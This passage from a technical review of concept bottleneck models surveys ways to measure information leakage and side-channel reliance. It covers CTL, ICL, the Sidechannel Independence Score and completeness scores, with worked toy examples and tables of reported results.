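Here Z is the content of the unlabelled units and C₋ᵢ means every concept except the *i*-th. The first discrepancy is zero when the unlabelled units hold exactly as much of the missing information as the photograph does. The second is zero when a concept's score, given everything else in the model, contributes as much to the answer as the concept's true value does given the other true values. These measures concern where the information is, not how much has leaked. They also do not guarantee that corrections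 are safe, since Verghese and colleagues proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any chosen amount even when Δ_L is zero and Δ_S is arbitrarily small.

### Accuracy above what the concepts allow

A simpler approach is to ask whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should permit. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the surplus

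Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor on true concepts, 0).

They tested it on photographs of ten kinds of clothing, with eight concepts that sort the items into six groups. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for instance, are all "tops". A predictor that uses only these concepts can get at most one kind right in each group, or 60% overall. A plain soft bottleneck reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points. By the same measure, nearly all of the 65.3% accuracy in Park's shuffled-label test was surplus.

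A positive surplus is strong evidence of leakage if the comparison uses the best possible predictor. On one synthetic task that three concepts fully determine, Parisini and colleagues found that a linear predictor given all three true values reached only 68.7% accuracy. A more flexible model could beat that figure without any leakage.

A surplus of zero is much weaker evidence, because a model can leak without exceeding the ceiling. If mistakes in detecting concepts lower a model's accuracy by eight points and leakage restores five, the model is still below the ceiling and Λ is zero. When the concept list is complete, as with the per-species bird labels, the ceiling is 100%, so Λ is always zero however much the scores leak. Λ does not apply to models with a side channel, which can exceed the ceiling without any leakage in their concept scores.

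Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, extended an older test that uses only irrelevant concepts, such as the "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores that Mahinpei and colleagues used to classify other digits. They rank the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to *k*, they train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one on predicted scores and one on true values. They compare the classifiers by F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases:

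gap_ℓ = F1(predicted scores) − F1(true values)

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), with Z = 1 − the average F1 on true values.

Dividing by Z makes the highest possible value 1. In the earlier example with only tigers and bears, the "fur" scores separate the two perfectly, but the true values do not help. If guessing gives an F1 of F, the gap is 1 − F and Z is also 1 − F, so LEAK is 1.

The early steps are the most informative because the true values of the least relevant concepts should barely help predict the answer. As more relevant concepts enter, the classifier on true values improves and leaves less room for a gap. The measure requires 2*k* classifiers, and since they are all linear, it misses leakage that only a non-linear label predictor could use.

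### Predicting the effect of corrections

Parisini and colleagues tested whether their scores predict how a model performs when a user corrects every concept. They trained a separate label predictor on the true concept values and subtracted the model's accuracy after full correction from that predictor's accuracy. A large difference means the model's own label predictor relied on something other than the true values.

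The table gives the correlation between each leakage score and the accuracy difference for soft models on eight datasets. Across these models, λ (the weight on the concept error) varied at least a thousandfold, and half the models passed their concept scores through a sigmoid. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), an older measure, trains a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's score.

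| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data, concepts weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numerical data, concepts strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, concepts unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, concepts related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, concepts unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, concepts related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
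| Bird photographs (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation with the effect of corrections was statistically significant on each. ICL was slightly behind the OIS on three datasets, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores outperform it throughout. Squaring the correlations shows that CTL accounts for 24% to 71% of the variation in the effect of corrections, with the lowest figure on skin lesions, the only medical dataset. The wide range of λ probably strengthened the correlations, since models with very weak concept training are easy to tell apart from those with very strong concept training.

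They also compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. Two models of the 3D shapes both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. After full correction, one remained perfect and the other fell to about 33%. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model, whereas the OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to separate them. In hard models CTL and ICL were close to zero, as they should be, but the OIS was not. Its formula is

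OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ,c) − π(c,c)‖,

where each entry of the table π is the AUC of one of the small networks and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The networks' random training is the source of the variation.

Parisini and colleagues count one model as leaking more than another only if both scores are higher, or if one is higher and the other is statistically indistinguishable. By this criterion, removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor on a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept scores then encoded relationships that the label predictor could not compute. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in soft models, and on the 3D shapes very high values increased it again.

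### Information in the scores that does not explain the answer

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of computer-drawn robots that belong to one of two types according to a known rule. In one setting, the concept list has 12 entries, six of which name foot shapes, but the test images include four other foot shapes that the list cannot describe. The researchers measured leakage in four kinds of model, including concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number; a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors; and an energy-based model, which rates how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together.

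They also tested "correcting" the concepts with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding leaves each yes-or-no answer the same, so any lost accuracy must have depended on information beyond those answers.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
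| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small difference between the two vector-based models means little. The accuracy changes are averages over the robots whose concepts were replaced.

The energy-based model appears almost free of leakage because it first predicts the answer directly from the image, without using its concept scores. Training therefore does little to push information about the answer into those scores. The model predicts from the concepts only after an intervention, and its accuracy then falls even if every concept keeps its value. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points with three automatically generated concept lists. A CTL near zero is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concept scores. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score addresses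 whether it does.

The plain bottleneck shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL is well above zero, but replacing its scores with its own yes-or-no answers changed nothing, apparently because its label predictor already works with such values. CTL measures the information in the scores, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

Leakage is harder to measure in concept embeddings because the label predictor receives vectors, and the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a concept's single true value from the estimate for its vector is therefore misleading. Parisini and colleagues instead average I(vector;y)/H(y) over the concepts and subtract nothing. This allows comparisons between models with vectors of the same size, but it does not separate leaked information from the information the concept itself carries about the label.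 They also computed CTL and ICL from the models' concept probabilities and found that both fell as concept training became stronger, while the vectors held more and more information about other concepts. If the 0.098 in the table comes from concept probabilities, as the description by Skirzyński and colleagues suggests, it may greatly understate the leakage.

### Leakage spread across several scores

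In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured CTL for six models on three sets of photographs. On all three, CTL was almost zero for the hard models and higher for the soft ones. They suggest that the soft models leaked relatively little because these models predicted the concepts almost perfectly.

Their accuracy figures for one dataset, PartImageNet, point to a different conclusion. It has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name parts of objects. A predictor given the true concepts reached about 12%, and the hard models reached 9% or 10%. The plain soft bottleneck reached 71%, a surplus of nearly 60 points over the predictor given the true concepts, with a concept accuracy of 99%. Its concept scores must have held a lot of extra information even though they were almost perfectly accurate.

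Averaging over concepts can make leakage look small when it is spread across many scores. If each of 40 scores held a different 2% of the information needed to identify the class, CTL would be 0.02, even though the scores together would hold 80%. CTL would also be 0.02 if all 40 scores held the same 2%.

Leakage can even be invisible in every single score. Suppose the model gives snakes matching scores for "fur" and "stripes", and gives frogs scores that differ:

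| "Fur" score | "Stripes" score | Probability if snake | Probability if frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 1/2 | 0 |

For both snakes and frogs, each score is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08, so neither score alone helps to tell them apart. Suppose also that tigers score 0.95 for both concepts, and that bears score 0.95 for "fur" and 0.02 or 0.08 at random for "stripes". Then CTL is zero for both concepts, and ICL is also zero. But anyone who compares the two scores can identify every snake and frog, so I(y;ĉ|c) is 0.5 bits, as much as in the first example.

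The tree-based estimate would probably miss this as well, because a first split on either score provides no information. The linear classifiers in the F1 test would probably miss it too. It would show up as 25 points of surplus accuracy, but only if the model's label predictor is non-linear and has learned to compare the scores.

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and co-workers proposed the Niche Impurity Score, which tests whether several concept scores together predict a concept outside the group. Parisini and colleagues found that the measure was high even for hard models and that, in their matched pairs, it was lower for the model that leaked more.

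## Side channels: designs, and tests of how far predictions depend on them

CTL and the other leakage scores measure only information that passes through the concept scores, not information that passes through a side channel. Suppose the model with the concepts "stripes" and "fur" gets one extra unit, *z*, which is 1 for snakes and 0 for every other animal. Snakes and frogs still have identical concept scores, but the label predictor can output "snake" when *z* is 1 and "frog" when it is 0. The model is now 100% accurate, although its concept scores leak nothing.

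Debot and Marra describe side-channel models with a single formula:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the concepts *c* and the side channel *z*. The first factor is the concept predictor, the second is the network that computes the side channel, and the third is the label predictor, which receives both. Take a photograph of a snake. If the concept predictor is certain that stripes and fur are absent, and *z* is 1 with probability 0.9, the probability of "snake" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Many models compute one definite value of *c* and *z* instead of probabilities, and for them the sum has a single term.

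Debot and Marra fitted six published designs to this formula. The designs differ in what *z* contains and in how the label predictor combines it with the concepts.

### What travels outside the concepts

Hybrid models have the simplest design, with unlabelled units beside the concept units. Only the error in the answer trains the unlabelled units, so they can hold anything that helps predict the answer, including information about the named concepts. Verghese and colleagues gave a bird classifier 50 concept scores and 32 unlabelled units that can take any value. Havasi and colleagues restrict their unlabelled units to 0 and 1, but this hardly limits what the units can carry. Their bird model has 100 of them, and eight could give each of the 200 species its own code.

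A newer hybrid by Marcou and colleagues models 20 unlabelled yes-or-no variables jointly with the concepts, using a Gaussian distribution that represents which of them tend to vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the related unlabelled variables. With one concept and one unlabelled variable, the adjustment is the change in the concept's score times the covariance of the two, divided by the concept's variance. This design does not quite fit Debot and Marra's formula, which treats *c* and *z* as independent given the input. To fit, the formula would need a joint term p(c,z|x) in place of the product p(c|x)p(z|x).

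Other models add the side channel's output to the class scores. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a pretrained network that turns each image into an embedding. They compute concept scores from the embedding and fit a sparse linear classifier to those scores. To reduce the remaining error, they then freeze this part and fit a correction, a second linear classifier that receives the whole embedding. The model sums the two classifiers' class scores. On CIFAR-100, with 170 concepts, accuracy was 52.0% without the correction and 68.0% with it, against 70.1% for the original model.

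The correction can recover the accuracy whatever the concepts are. If *e* is the embedding, the concept part computes *WCe*, where *C* turns the embedding into concept scores and *W* contains the classifier's weights. The correction adds *Re*, so the total is (*WC* + *R*)*e*. This reproduces any linear classifier *V* on the embedding if *R* = *V* − *WC*. *R* is not restricted to information that the concepts lack. Because the concept part is frozen, a user sees the same concept weights with and without the correction, even where the predictions differ.

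An editing experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggests that the correction does carry information about named concepts. They trained models on ten tasks with a misleading cue, such as a dog in every training photograph of a table, and tested them on photographs without that cue. Removing the weight of the misleading concept and rescaling the others raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the correction but by only 5.8 points with it. They suggest that the gain was smaller because the correction still held information about the cue. However, the gap almost disappeared in a second experiment, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove. Accuracy then rose by 9.9 points without the correction and 9.4 points with it.

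Concept embedding models have a less visible side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A small scoring layer turns the pair into the probability *p* that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

*p* × (present vector) + (1 − *p*) × (absent vector).

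A user sees only *p*. Suppose *p* for "fur" is exactly 0 for both snakes and frogs, so the label predictor receives the "absent" vector. The network computes that vector separately for each photograph, and it could be (1, 0) for snakes and (0, 1) for frogs. Rounding *p* would not remove this difference.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the vectors as an alternative to the unlabelled units of hybrid models, which they criticised for carrying information unconnected to any concept. Concept labels train the vectors only through *p*, so the vectors can still carry plenty of other information. Debot and Marra therefore treat *p* as the concept and both vectors as the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga later classed all such bypasses as leakage.

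The side channel can also be a choice among rules. The concept memory reasoner, which Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, learns a list of logical rules for each possible answer. Each rule requires a given concept to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it. A neural network, the selector, uses the image to pick one rule, and the model applies that rule to the concepts.

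Suppose the rules for "snake" are "no stripes and no fur" and "stripes and fur", and that a snake and a frog in two photographs both have no stripes and no fur. The selector can pick the first rule for the snake, which gives "yes", and the second for the frog, which gives "no". Both answers are right and follow logically from the selected rule and the concepts. But since the concepts are the same, only the selector's choice separates the two photographs, and the rules do not explain that choice.

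Debot and colleagues proved that a selector can force any answer with just three rules:

- "always yes"
- "yes if every concept is present"
- "yes if every concept is absent"

To get "yes", the selector picks the rule "always yes". To get "no" when at least one concept is absent, it picks "yes if every concept is present". When all are present, it picks "yes if every concept is absent". The model can therefore match an unconstrained network, whatever concepts are on its list. In a test that required three facial attributes to be right at once, the model reached 63.2%, against 65.3% for an unconstrained network and about 50% for ordinary bottlenecks.

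Written rules have the advantage that users can check them before deployment. The answer has to follow from whichever rule the selector picks, so Debot and colleagues were able to verify that one of their models would never predict wavy hair for someone it had scored as bald. A rulebook that contains "always yes" would fail such a check. The researchers also added a training term that favours rules resembling the examples they apply to, but it covers only examples whose correct answer is "yes".

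### Cutting the side channel off from the input

The formula suggests a direct test of how much a model depends on its side channel. In default mode, the model uses p(z|x). In bottleneck mode, Debot and Marra replace it with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so the image can influence the answer only through the concepts. One way to obtain p(z) is to average p(z|x) over the training examples.

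In the example with four equally common animals, *z* is 1 only for snakes, so under p(z) it is 1 with probability 1/4. The model's answers for tigers and bears stay the same, because their concepts identify them. For any photograph without stripes or fur, the model now gives "snake" a probability of 1/4 and "frog" 3/4. It therefore answers "frog" for both snakes and frogs, so its answer changes for every snake.

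The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer:

SIS = P(answer in default mode = answer in bottleneck mode).

The SIS here is 75%. If the side channel held the whole answer and the label predictor ignored the concepts, bottleneck mode would give the same answer for every photograph, and the SIS would be 25%.

The SIS also gives an upper bound on how much accuracy depends on the side channel. If the model gets an input right in one mode and wrong in the other, its two answers differ, so the gap in accuracy can't exceed 1 − SIS. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a similar comparison of their model with and without its correction. The two versions mostly agreed when the concept part was confident, and the correction mainly changed answers that were likely to be wrong, so they concluded that it changed answers only when this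 was needed. But the correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, so the two versions agreed on at most 84% of inputs there.

Researchers can only estimate the SIS from a sample of *n* test cases. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more:

P(|estimate − SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Their example of a 95% confidence interval, 58% to 62% for an estimate of 60% on 1,000 cases, is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, a margin of about 4.3 points either way, so the interval should be 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 cases. The usual normal approximation is less cautious but still gives a margin of about 3 points for 1,000 cases.

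The lowest plausible SIS depends on the task. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of inputs and bottleneck mode always answers "yes", the SIS is 80% even though the concepts contribute nothing. The score also counts only changes in the final answer, so a fall in the probability of "tiger" from 99% to 51% does not change it. For models with vectors as side channels, Debot and Marra approximate p(z) by the average vector. That vector may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training, so a low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar input.

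Bottleneck mode does not reduce leakage. A model without a side channel always has an SIS of 100%, even if its "fur" score is 0.02 for snakes and 0.08 for frogs, which separates two animals that both lack fur. If the concept scores leak, the SIS therefore does not show that an answer depends on the concepts.

### The penalty and the results on CelebA

Debot and Marra also use the difference between the modes as a penalty in training. The model then minimises

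error in the answer + α × error in the concepts + β × difference between the two modes,

where α and β are weights that the developer chooses. The difference is between probabilities, because a count of changed answers would give training no gradual signal to follow.

The snakes and frogs show how β works. Suppose default mode gives the correct animal a probability of *q*, while bottleneck mode gives each of the two 50%. With total variation as the measure of difference, each photograph of a snake or frog contributes

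−ln *q* + β(*q* − 0.5).

This is lowest at *q* = 1/β, as long as that lies between 0.5 and 1. When β is 1 or less, the best *q* is 1 and the model uses the side channel fully. At β = 1.5 it is 0.67, and from β = 2 upward it is 0.5, so the model no longer uses the side channel. The SIS does not reflect the gradual part of this change. For any β below 2, cutting off the side channel changes the answer for one of the two animals, so the SIS stays at 75% until it jumps to 100% at β = 2.

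Debot and Marra tested the penalty on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Three attributes ("male", "young" and "attractive") served as the answers and the other 37 as the concepts. The tests covered concept embeddings, a model that generates a new rule for each image, the concept memory reasoner, and two hybrid models, one using a neural network to predict the label and the other a linear layer. To limit leakage, they rounded the concept scores and did not use errors in the answers to train the concept predictor.

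Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, so their answers often changed without the side channel. The penalty raised SIS substantially, and different values of β gave different trade-offs between accuracy and independence. The plots show only the best trade-offs from a search over three network sizes and 13 values of β, so a developer who tried a single setting could do worse.

Some of the improvement may also come from a change in how bottleneck mode works. Models trained with the penalty learn p(z) during training, whereas the others use an average computed afterwards. A learned value probably suits the label predictor better, which would raise the SIS even if the model relied on its side channel as much as before.

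Debot and Marra compared the penalty with two other methods that encourage a hybrid model to use its concepts. One switches off the whole side channel for a random share of training batches, and the other trains the concept part to predict the answer by itself. Both raised the SIS by less than the penalty did, which is unsurprising because only the penalty directly targets the difference that the SIS measures. The penalty also made the models more responsive to corrections.

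The penalty's effect is clearest in the hybrid model with a linear layer, whose most accurate version reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled units such as "z11", which have no known meaning. Adding the penalty shifted the largest weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and sharply increased the concepts' share of the total weight.

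So the model had relied on unlabelled units that it could largely do without, losing 0.19 points of accuracy. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because a unit that repeats what the concepts provide is as useful to the label predictor as one that adds something new. However, both accuracies are for default mode, with the side channel still connected, so they do not show how accurate predictions from the concepts alone would be. Reliance on a side channel also does not prove that a concept is missing, because the channel can compensate for a label predictor too simple to combine the concepts, as it did in a digit-addition task.

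### Completeness is a different question

Havasi and colleagues use a side-channel model to estimate their completeness score, the ratio I(Y;C) / I(Y;X,C). After training, they fit a small extra network, q(z|c), that guesses the side channel from the concepts, and calculate

[H(y) + average log p(y | *c*, *z* guessed from the concepts)] / [H(y) + average log p(y | *c*, *z* computed from the input)].

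For the four animals, H(y) is 2 bits. When *z* is computed from the photograph, the model identifies every animal with certainty, so the average logarithm is 0 and the denominator is 2. When *z* is guessed from "no stripes, no fur", the model gives snakes and frogs a probability of one half each. The logarithm is then −1 for half the photographs and 0 for the rest, so its average is −0.5 and the numerator is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The estimate is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which matches the exact ratio.

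Havasi and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where the task was to predict a score that warns of deterioration. Completeness rose to 1 on both as they added groups of concepts. The models matched the accuracy of jointly trained soft bottlenecks when they used the side channel, and that of models with no side channel when *z* was guessed from the concepts.

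They concluded that the side channel holds exactly the information the concepts lack, but the two accuracies do not establish this. If the side channel also duplicated the concepts, the extra network could predict the duplicated part from the concepts, and both accuracies would be unchanged.

Havasi and colleagues also recommend the completeness score as a guide to how heavily a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra disagree, because a model can take its whole answer from the side channel even when the concept list is complete. The exact values for five versions of the animal classifier show how far the two scores can diverge:

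| Concept list | What the label predictor uses | Completeness | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, fur | Concepts only | 0.75 | 100% |
| Stripes, fur | Concepts, and *z* to tell snakes from frogs | 0.75 | 75% |
| Stripes, fur | Side channel only | 0.75 | 25% |
| Stripes, fur, scales | Concepts only | 1 | 100% |
| Stripes, fur, scales | Side channel only | 1 | 25% |

Unlike the SIS, completeness depends only on the concept list and the data, not on how the model uses them. However, the estimate of completeness assumes that the model has learned to use everything in the input. For the model that has only "stripes" and "fur" and ignores its side channel, the numerator and denominator are both 1.5, so the estimate is 1 instead of 0.75. A strong penalty on the side channel could therefore make an incomplete list look complete.

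The disagreement is partly about what counts as relying on concepts. If the list is complete, an observer could work out the side channel's content from the true concepts, so in one sense the answer contains nothing beyond them. But the model computes that content from the image, so correcting "scales" doesn't change it. Debot and Marra also object to guessing *z* from the concepts, because it puts another neural network between the concepts and the answer. Their fixed p(z) avoids this but makes the bottleneck mode weaker.

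### The share of weight or importance on the concepts

In a linear model, the concepts' share of the total weight, as in the comparison for "young", is a flawed measure of reliance because it depends on the scale of the units. If an unlabelled unit's values become 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller, every prediction stays the same, but the unit's share of the weight becomes much smaller. This rescaling is possible because unlabelled units have no fixed scale, unlike rounded concept scores, which are always 0 or 1. The SIS doesn't depend on the units' scale, and it also works for label predictors that aren't linear.

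Kalampalikis and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by measuring importance through prediction error. Their Concept Channel Importance (CCI) is

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z),

where φ_c is the importance of the concepts and φ_z that of the side channel. Each importance is the average of two quantities: how much the group reduces the error by itself, and how much it reduces the error when the other group is already available.

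If a model makes the best use of its inputs, these reductions are mutual information. With "stripes", "fur" and the unit that is 1 only for snakes, the concepts alone provide 1.5 bits, the unit alone provides 0.81 bits, and together they provide 2 bits. The importance of the concepts is therefore (1.5 + 1.19)/2 ≈ 1.34 bits, the importance of the side channel is (0.81 + 0.5)/2 ≈ 0.66 bits, and the CCI is 0.67.

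Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping the CCI above 0.5, and they raise it by switching off the whole side channel at random during training. On bird photographs, their model kept nearly the same accuracy when they removed up to 55% of the concepts, but the CCI fell. When the side channel was off 80% of the time in training, the CCI stayed above 0.5 even with about a tenth of the concepts left. When it was off 10% of the time, the CCI dropped below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were removed.

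A CCI above 0.5 means that the concepts matter more than the side channel on average, but the model may still rely heavily on the side channel for particular inputs. The animal classifier has a CCI of 0.67, although the side channel always determines the choice between "snake" and "frog". The clothing task, where eight concepts allow at most 60% accuracy, is more realistic. Kalampalikis and colleagues chose a setting intended to keep the model reliant on its concepts, and the model reached 92.4% accuracy. A version without the side channel reached 57.1%, which suggests that the concept scores leaked little. If so, cutting off the side channel would change at least 32% of the model's answers, and its SIS could be no higher than about 68%.

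## How much information must bypass the named concepts to recover accuracy

A side channel can restore full accuracy only if it carries the information that the named concepts lack. The true concepts leave an average of H(Y|C) bits of uncertainty about the label, and a message cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy. If the input determines the label, a side channel *z* that makes every answer correct must therefore satisfy

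H(*z*) ≥ I(Y;*z*|C) = H(Y|C).

For the four animals, with "stripes" and "fur" as the concepts, this lower limit is 0.5 bits. The unit that is 1 only for snakes is enough to reach full accuracy. It has a capacity of 1 bit, because it has two possible values, but it holds 0.81 bits, because it is 1 in only a quarter of the photographs. Of these, 0.31 bits repeat what the concepts already imply (an animal with fur is not a snake), and the model needs the other 0.5 bits. If the label predictor does not use the unit, however, the information used is zero. The capacity available, the information used and the information needed can therefore all differ.

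If the photograph leaves some doubt about the label, no side channel can supply all of H(Y|C). The most it can add is I(Y;X|C), the information that the photograph holds beyond the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga shows what this means for training. When every concept has its true value and the label predictor is ideal, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C),

where R is the content of the unlabelled units. Each new bit about the label lowers the error by one bit (0.69 in the natural-log units used earlier), while a bit that repeats the concepts doesn't lower it at all.

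### A worked example with 100 classes

The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 superclasses of five classes each, and every class has the same number of images. The superclass "large carnivores", for instance, contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. If the superclasses are the named concepts, the quantities are

H(Y) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits

I(Y;C) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits

H(Y|C) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

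The concepts supply 65% of the information about the class, but they identify only its superclass. Each superclass contains five classes, so accuracy cannot exceed 20% from the concepts alone. Adding a side message with *m* possible values lets the model correctly identify *m* of the five, which raises the maximum accuracy to *m*/5, up to 100% at *m* = 5.

| Possible values of the message | Bits | Highest possible accuracy |
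|---|---|---|
| 1 (no message) | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 100% |
| 8 | 3 | 100% |

The same five values can be reused for every superclass because the label predictor also receives the superclass. For example, the third value could mean "lion" for large carnivores and "rose" for flowers. Without any concepts, the message would need 100 values, or seven yes-or-no units instead of three.

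The table assumes that the message never contains an error. Suppose instead that it names the right class 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other four at random. Accuracy is again 80%, but the message now holds only

log₂ 5 − H(0.2) − 0.2 × log₂ 4 ≈ 2.32 − 0.72 − 0.40 = 1.20 bits

about the class, where H(0.2) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 20%. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that 80% accuracy is impossible with less. It can therefore turn a measured accuracy into a minimum amount of information.

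### Why the number of units says little

A single unit that can take any value can carry all the information missing from the named concepts. Let *z* be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the five classes in a superclass. A linear label predictor can give class *k* the score *kz* − *k*²/2, plus a large bonus if the class belongs to the named superclass. When *z* is 3, the scores of the five classes before the bonus are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so class 3 wins. If *z* runs from 0 to 99 instead, the same formula identifies all 100 classes without using the concepts. Debot and Marra make the same point with a model that has a linear label predictor and one side-channel unit, which may encode the entire label or hold a constant and contribute nothing.

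Computers often store such a unit as a 32-bit number, so 500 of them have a nominal capacity of 16,000 bits. But identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes only log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits, so the 500 units can't hold more information than that about the species.

Information can bypass the concepts even in a model with no unlabelled units. In the majority task of Mahinpei and colleagues, two of the three concepts leave 0.5 bits of the answer undetermined, because they disagree half the time and the third then decides the answer. The jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts recovered its accuracy through leakage in the concept scores.

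Kalampalikis and colleagues found barely used units in the side channel of their clothing classifier, which had ten units, one for each kind of item. The concepts already identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags, and they sort the other six kinds into two groups of three. The missing information is therefore 0.6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.95 bits, and a message with three possible values would be enough. After training, the units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied widely between images, whereas some of the unnecessary ones, such as the unit for trousers, varied little. Low variation is only weak evidence that a unit is unused, because the label predictor can magnify small differences. In a model of celebrity faces, however, the only side-channel unit had a variance of zero, which shows conclusively that it was unused.

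Models can also use a side channel when they need no extra information. Debot and Marra tested this on a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits' values. The concepts determine the sum, so H(Y|C) is zero. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on their side channels, even when the label predictor was a neural network that could have learned to add the digits. When training also penalized side-channel use, these models became accurate without the side channel.

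A linear label predictor may need a side channel even when H(Y|C) is zero. Debot and Marra's example is an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear rule gets all four combinations right, so such a model reaches at most 75% accuracy if they are equally common. Two side-channel units can fix this, one for "first but not second" and one for "second but not first". They add no information beyond the concepts, but they do a calculation that the label predictor cannot. H(Y|C) is therefore the additional information an ideal label predictor needs, and a simpler one may need more.

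### Accuracy on shortened concept lists

The CUB bird photographs are the dataset most often used to test the effect of removing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga plotted the accuracy of soft bottleneck models against the number of concepts in the concept list. Models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy with short lists than models that do not.

In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) replaced randomly chosen concepts with unlabelled units, keeping the combined total at 112. Their model's accuracy changed only slightly as they replaced more concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model, with no units to replace the removed concepts, became much less accurate.

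Marcou and colleagues give exact figures for two list lengths, for both the birds and the animal photographs in the AwA2 dataset. Their residual model, the October 2026 hybrid with 20 unlabelled variables, has two versions, one of which is also trained to predict correctly when every concept has its true value.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
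|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual model, basic training | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual model, extra training on true concepts | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

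On the full lists, the residual model was at most about two points more accurate than the models without a side channel, which makes sense because the true concepts already determine the label. On the short lists, it was about 19 points more accurate than the stochastic bottleneck for birds and 23 points more accurate for animals.

The gain for animals almost certainly comes from information missing from the vocabulary. Shortening the concept list lowered accuracy by 24 points for both the classifier on true concepts and the hard bottleneck. The residual model also exceeded the 76.2% that a linear classifier reached with the true values of the nine concepts. That figure is probably close to the highest accuracy those concepts allow, because every animal of a kind has the same concept values and a linear classifier can tell any two different sets of yes-or-no values apart.

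The bird results are harder to interpret because the amount of missing information depends on how the species share concept labels. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so if the species are equally common, a best possible accuracy of 84.9% means that the 22 concepts produce about 170 different sets of labels for the 200 species. If 30 pairs of species each share a set, the missing information is 60/200 × 1 = 0.3 bits. If one set covers 31 species, it is 31/200 × log₂ 31 ≈ 0.77 bits. All other arrangements fall between these two, so a side channel needs to add less than one bit, on average, to the true values of the 22 concepts.

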